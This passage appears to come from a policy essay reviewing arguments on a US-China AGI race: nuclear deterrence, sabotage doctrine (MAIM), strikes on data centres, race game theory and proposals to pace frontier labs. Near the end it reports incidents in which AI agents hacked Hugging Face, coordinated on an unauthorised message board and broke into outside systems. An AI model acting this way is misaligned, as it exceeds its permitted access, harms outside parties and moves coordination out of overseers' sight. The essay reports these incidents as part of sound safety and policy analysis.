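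In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale adds that a surprise attack in peacetime would be much easier. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, so the 100 hidden launchers in the calculation above would be at known locations. This is a good objection to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who mostly discuss forces that have already dispersed. A state worried about such an attack can keep more of its forces on the move, but this would lead to more accidents.

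The cost estimates are weaker. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, where research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration about 21 percent. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, but his example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. He expects components and factory engineering to get cheaper too, but those savings would have to provide most of the reduction. Today's American system is also far from what he describes. It has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Firing four at each missile would raise the odds to about 96 percent, if the misses are independent, but would use up the whole stock on 11 missiles.

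Winter-Levy observes that other states can notice and respond to physical changes, such as filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile shield. But a rival may never learn of better software for reading existing satellite images. A sudden and secret advance therefore seems most plausible against mobile launchers, where the defences are also cheapest.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very fast progress could upset their conclusion. Winter-Levy says that dangerous windows open if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Lalwani says that a sudden takeoff "could really change the calculus on the nuclear deterrence question". In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress,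 before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment.

Even then, Winter-Levy expects armies and leaders to slow any move to attack. Forces would have to adopt the new systems and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the target, and a president would have to risk relying on an AI system's conclusion that it had found all the target's nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with the bomb. That precedent is limited evidence, because a leader in the late 1940s had less reason to fear a rival's next breakthrough.

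Whether deterrence would survive depends most on the length of the leading country's advantage. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient AI advantage. A follower months behind, as China was in late 2026, would have similar AI long before the leader had launched its satellites, and could use it to hide its forces better. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are therefore probably right while the gap stays near its present size. If self-improving AI widened it to several years, their confidence would no longer be justified.

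### Sabotage as a source of stability

Kissinger and colleagues start from leaders' fears and hardly discuss nuclear forces. They think anyone who gained superintelligent AI might first want to stop anyone else from getting it, and would assume rivals were thinking the same. AI could sabotage a competing programme in secret, as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, or flood a country with disinformation to turn its public against AI.

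They also doubt that states could tell who was ahead. Countries might hide their progress or publish misleading research, and a single breakthrough could change who was leading. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission and worked out that they were building a bomb. With AI, it might be much harder to tell from a rival's silence how close it was. In war, they expect AI to make weapons so precise that a rival's intentions matter more than its capabilities, and they expect data centres to become targets. They worry that a machine that feels no pain would have no reason to stop fighting, just as a chess program that hasn't been told how the game ends would play on to the last pawn.

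Kissinger and colleagues hope that AI might find diplomatic settlements people have missed, and states might accept it as an impartial mediator. But a state that suspects a rival of corrupting its intelligence is unlikely to trust a mediator whose workings it can't inspect, particularly if the rival's companies built it.

Four months later, outside the magazine, Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which explained the proposal the week it was released, describes a scenario in which Beijing is about to reach self-improving superintelligence first. Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. Beijing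 and Moscow could be expected to threaten an American project in the same way. If every state expects its project to be sabotaged, none has much reason to seek supremacy.

The same reasoning is an argument against an American Manhattan Project. Under MAIM, rivals would not wait for Aschenbrenner's government project to secure its lead, and they would learn from a declared national programme what to attack and when. Under the proposal, Washington would still strengthen its cyberattack capabilities, watch rival projects more closely, track AI chips as if they were uranium, and expand domestic chip-making.

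Whether the threats would work is much less certain. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before a rival finishes a project that may look like ordinary research. Schmidt, Kissinger and Mundie explain why such a project would be so hard to detect. Sabotage also has to come early, since copies of a trained model can survive the loss of the data centre that made it. Pimpale similarly warns that intervention will fail once the leader has trained sufficiently capable AI. A threatened country might also move its data centres underground and speed up its work instead of backing down.

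Nuclear deterrence also limits MAIM. A state that bombs a nuclear power's data centres risks nuclear war, so it would have to believe that a rival's superintelligence would be worse. Winter-Levy notes that leaders know what nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows what losing a race to AGI would mean. If he and Lalwani are right that second-strike forces will probably survive, rivals have less reason to attack and MAIM's threats are less believable. MAIM works best if governments are convinced that superintelligence would end deterrence, but that belief is also the most likely to push them into the risky launch postures described above.

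By August 2026 CNAS, a prominent Washington think tank, was discussing such attacks in practical terms. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, examines how AGI would affect US-China competition, assuming that it is imminent or already exists. Stokes agrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence. He divides the contest into four phases: neither country has AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases could blur together if nobody can observe AGI's arrival, a difficulty MAIM also faces.

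Stokes nevertheless wants officials to run an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. The options include cyberattacks, which Stokes thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and conventional bombing (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Bombing is feasible, since Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Stokes recognises that strikes on China could start a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called attacking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

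CNAS also wants AGI on the agenda of the talks that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in May 2026. A private exercise could be useful, if only because planners might discover how poor their options are. But if details leaked, Beijing would have good reason to move its data centres underground and its missile launchers out of their garrisons.

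## How the risk of losing control was weighed against being first

Plans for deterrence and sabotage assume that a government controls the AI it has built. Most of the essayists accept that it might not, but they tend to look for ways to reduce that danger without giving up America's lead.

### Managing the risk from in front

Kahl and Mitre put loss of control in the last of their five races, the race to the bottom, in which each country is tempted to cut corners on safety because the other might. They fear that criminals or rogue states will misuse AI, that armed forces will escalate by accident, or that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. In 2025 they reported warnings from experts at the leading labs that models would probably become able that year to help design pathogens or launch devastating cyberattacks.

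Kahl and Mitre want the government to run simulations of crises caused by rogue AI or catastrophic misuse. They also want narrow cooperation with China, modeled on the guardrails that Washington and Moscow built around their nuclear rivalry, which could start with sharing information about AI incidents and good safety practice. These steps are sensible and inexpensive, but they would not end the competition that may lead both countries to cut corners. Kahl and Mitre also want strict export controls, which give Beijing little reason to be open about its own accidents.

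Chorev and Predd are more concerned with whether officials will be ready for a crisis. They think AI could upset a president's plans this decade, as other crises have before. George W. Bush meant to reduce America's commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks. Obama was trying to pull out of the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back in. Biden wanted stable relations with Moscow, and then Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but had mostly not planned for the worst they might produce. If AI causes a similar crisis, Chorev and Predd think some measures that look infeasible today will seem obvious.

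Something like this happened in April 2026, as Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described in the Council's June interview *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. The Trump administration had let Biden's safety arrangements wither. It then discovered that Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out cyberattacks that might destabilise the financial system. Officials restricted the model, later allowed a wider release, and then told Anthropic to withdraw it. OpenAI also had a powerful hacking model but received no such order. Officials could have settled beforehand who may order a withdrawal and on what evidence, though they would not have learned from a plan how dangerous Mythos was.

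Buchanan and Collins argue that by staying ahead in AI, America can stop authoritarian states from using it to reshape the world. But a lead won't prevent a terrorist from designing a pathogen, or an AI system from causing a catastrophe through actions its makers never intended. They want government and industry to work together to weigh these dangers against the benefits. For now they rely on voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Some companies give the center access to models before release. It has also worked with the Department of Energy and Anthropic to assess whether models have dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons.

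They go further in one passage, writing that if a single user could cause catastrophic harm, the government would have to consider sweeping regulations "even if that slows innovation". But this passage is about misuse, and they propose nothing comparable for a system that acts against its makers' intentions, though extra time would be at least as useful in that case.

Sullivan and Feldman give restraint the most attention. In World One, where superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy and China is racing, they consider an agreement to limit development until both countries' safety systems catch up. They call it "fragile and hard to sustain" because neither side would trust the other, compliance would be hard to verify, and a country that cheated might gain a great deal.

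They are more hopeful about restraint in three other worlds, where there would be less pressure to cut corners. In World Two, the United States has no close rival and could slow down by itself. In World Three, anyone can copy superintelligence, and a shared fear of terrorists and rogue states might make a deal with China more viable. In World Four, they find the case for holding back "somewhat more compelling", though China might race in secret.

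Sullivan and Feldman define their worlds by three questions, none of which is whether people could control a superintelligence. They suggest adding that question once superintelligence is clearly within reach, which seems late. If superintelligence is likely to be uncontrollable, building it first is worth much less, and their advice for the first four worlds would have to change.

The measures these eight authors recommend for now, such as exercises, voluntary tests and talks, would barely reduce the United States' lead. They accept a slower pace only in circumstances they treat as hypothetical.

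### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the Commission called for a new Manhattan Project, Katzke and Futerman (2024) asked in *The Manhattan Trap* what follows if the advocates of racing are right. They granted that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival.

The first thing that follows is a danger of war. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence, so a rival that understood this might attack an American project before it was finished. America could avoid the danger in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find fault with each:

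- The rival might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have no reason to race against it.
- America might keep the project secret. But the project would need enormous data centres, and Soviet spies penetrated even the original Manhattan Project.
- The rival might hold back because it expected to win. But then the race would be so close that America had no time to spare for safety, which rules out Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a clear lead on it.

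The premises also imply that loss of control would be both worse and more likely. A system that can defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up. Fast improvement leaves little time to work out how to control each new system, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should also expect a higher risk of losing control, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

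Finally, they argue that winning the race could destroy liberal democracy, which advocates of racing usually want to defend against China. The few people who controlled a decisive weapon would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over Beijing, which would make a coup far easier. A race adds to the problem because the builders would have to work quickly and in secret.

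Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In the scores they use to illustrate the trust dilemma, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

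If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

However, the result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If that score were 8 instead of 2, a government would need to be more than 33 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If it were above 10, the government would race even if it trusted its rival completely. The main disagreement is over how much winning would be worth, given the risks of racing.

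Katzke and Futerman also state the strongest reply to their own argument. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate America. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build, because the risk is lower. One side's restraint may leave the outcome to a less careful rival. The LessWrong post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes a common version of this reply, that China would race whatever America did, so diplomacy isn't worth trying.

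The strength of the reply depends on how careful China would be. If China ran the same 10 percent risk of losing control as America, holding back would leave a 2 percent chance that China loses control and an 18 percent chance that it dominates. Assuming an American success would stop China, building would raise the chance of losing control by 8 points and remove the 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance. Building would be the better choice only if losing control is less than 2.25 times as bad as being dominated, and many people would say it is far worse than that if it could mean human extinction. But if China were careless enough to run a 50 percent risk, the chance of losing control would be 10 percent whether or not America built, and holding back would only add a 10 percent chance of Chinese dominance.

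A weaker part of the paper is its claim that the two countries could verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control is unlikely to work for AI in general, because inspectors could hardly tell military from civilian uses. They think a superintelligence project would stand out, however, because it would need huge data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. The shorter version in AI Frontiers proposes outside auditors, controls built into chips, and perhaps an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. But by late 2026 the labs closest to superintelligence were selling their models to the public and using similar models to speed up their own research. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or doing that research.

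The argument is much stronger against Aschenbrenner and the Commission than against the former officials Kahl and Mitre, who can reject its first premise because they doubt that being first would be decisive. But if they are right, America would lose less by slowing down, so they could recommend more restraint than they do.

### Accidents in American labs

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR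 urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. This would also produce the kind of information that Kahl and Mitre want to share with China.

None of these systems was a superintelligence, and the break-ins ended, so the incidents of 2026 fall well short of what the essayists feared. Sullivan and Feldman assume that in World Five, where AI never reaches superintelligence, officials should worry less about loss of control and more about misuse, but the incidents suggest that officials would have to worry about both.

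The best-documented cases also come from American companies, whose closest competitors are other American companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Kahl and Mitre, by contrast, describe a race between countries. To the extent that the race is between American firms, the US government can slow it without China's consent by applying the same rules to all of them.

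Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. He asks Congress for rules that include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but his plan would have labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

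A single wait of the proposed length could use up most or all of the 64 days by which Chinese labs trail on public tests, or between a fifth and two fifths of the eight to ten months by which they trail on private ones. The time actually lost would be smaller, because a lab could continue its research with older models during the wait. But each much stronger model would require another wait, which Chinese labs would not have to observe.

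According to Axios, David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wants rules that favour it. Karpf, a critic of the industry, is also suspicious, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to that essay, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, since rules that slow every company tend to keep the leader ahead. Congress therefore has good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it would still have to decide whether the labs can control what they are building.

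Mallaby also wants compulsory rules. He argues that one lab's restraint changes little, because AI would keep advancing even if Google left the race tomorrow. He wants a federal agency to test frontier models and block the release of dangerous ones, as regulators already do with medicines. He credits the Biden team with seeing the danger early but faults it for settling for voluntary commitments, the approach that Buchanan and Collins still defend. However, testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents responsible were internal. Amodei's proposal to regulate training as well would address that problem more directly.

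### Whether China would slow down too

Rules for American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue. Mallaby thinks a real slowdown needs both governments. By his account, Biden's former officials usually say that the Chinese cheat, don't care about safety and won't send senior people to talks. He visited four Chinese cities in March 2026 and found more concern about safety than Washington assumes, though he admits he was there for only eight days and may have met the wrong people.

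Better evidence came in November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit Beijing to anything, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the leading country to slow down. Still, it is now harder to assume that China would race regardless of what America did.

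Neither the United States nor China has made a firm commitment to slow down, and neither signed the Paris Call, which President Macron of France launched on 9 November. Its text, which appears in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The companies that signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA says the agreement lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

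Mallaby's priority is a narrower deal. He thinks rough parity could prevent an AI-powered war between the superpowers, as it did in the Cold War, and he worries more about criminals and terrorists. Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, and once a model is public nobody can switch it off. Barry's estimate of how far such models lag in hacking skills implied that an open equivalent of Mythos would arrive in late 2026. Mallaby would relax some chip controls if China agreed to help stop such models from spreading. This should be easier to agree on than mutual restraint, because neither country would have to stop its own research. But China would have to restrict the cheap open models it uses to compete abroad, and it might want a lot of chips in return.

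### The "singularity delusion"

Mallaby says that Trump officials talk to him about staying ahead of China but have nothing to say about the spread of dangerous models. He and his colleague Sebastian Elbaum had addressed the wider problem in *The AI Trilemma*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026 (Elbaum and Mallaby, 2026). In Mallaby's summary, Washington wants to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, but these goals partly conflict.

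People who expect an imminent singularity, in which self-improving AI puts the leader out of reach, settle the conflict by prioritizing being first above everything else. Mallaby calls this the "singularity delusion". Companies, government offices and armies still have to adopt even a brilliant model. Managers will argue about how to use it, customers may have to agree to the use of their data, and somebody has to be liable for mistakes. A country also needs data centres and electricity to run the model across its economy. He therefore thinks the winner may be the country that puts AI to work, and that a government fixated on the frontier will neglect both adoption and the danger of proliferation.

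These frictions are a good reason to doubt that one lab's breakthrough would settle the contest between two countries, but they are much less reassuring about loss of control. A lab that uses AI in its own research doesn't need customers' permission and already has the chips. METR found signs of self-improvement inside Anthropic, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were ones OpenAI had not released to customers. Slow adoption would delay much of the power a country gets from superintelligence, but the lab that built it could lose control of it long before the country gained that power.
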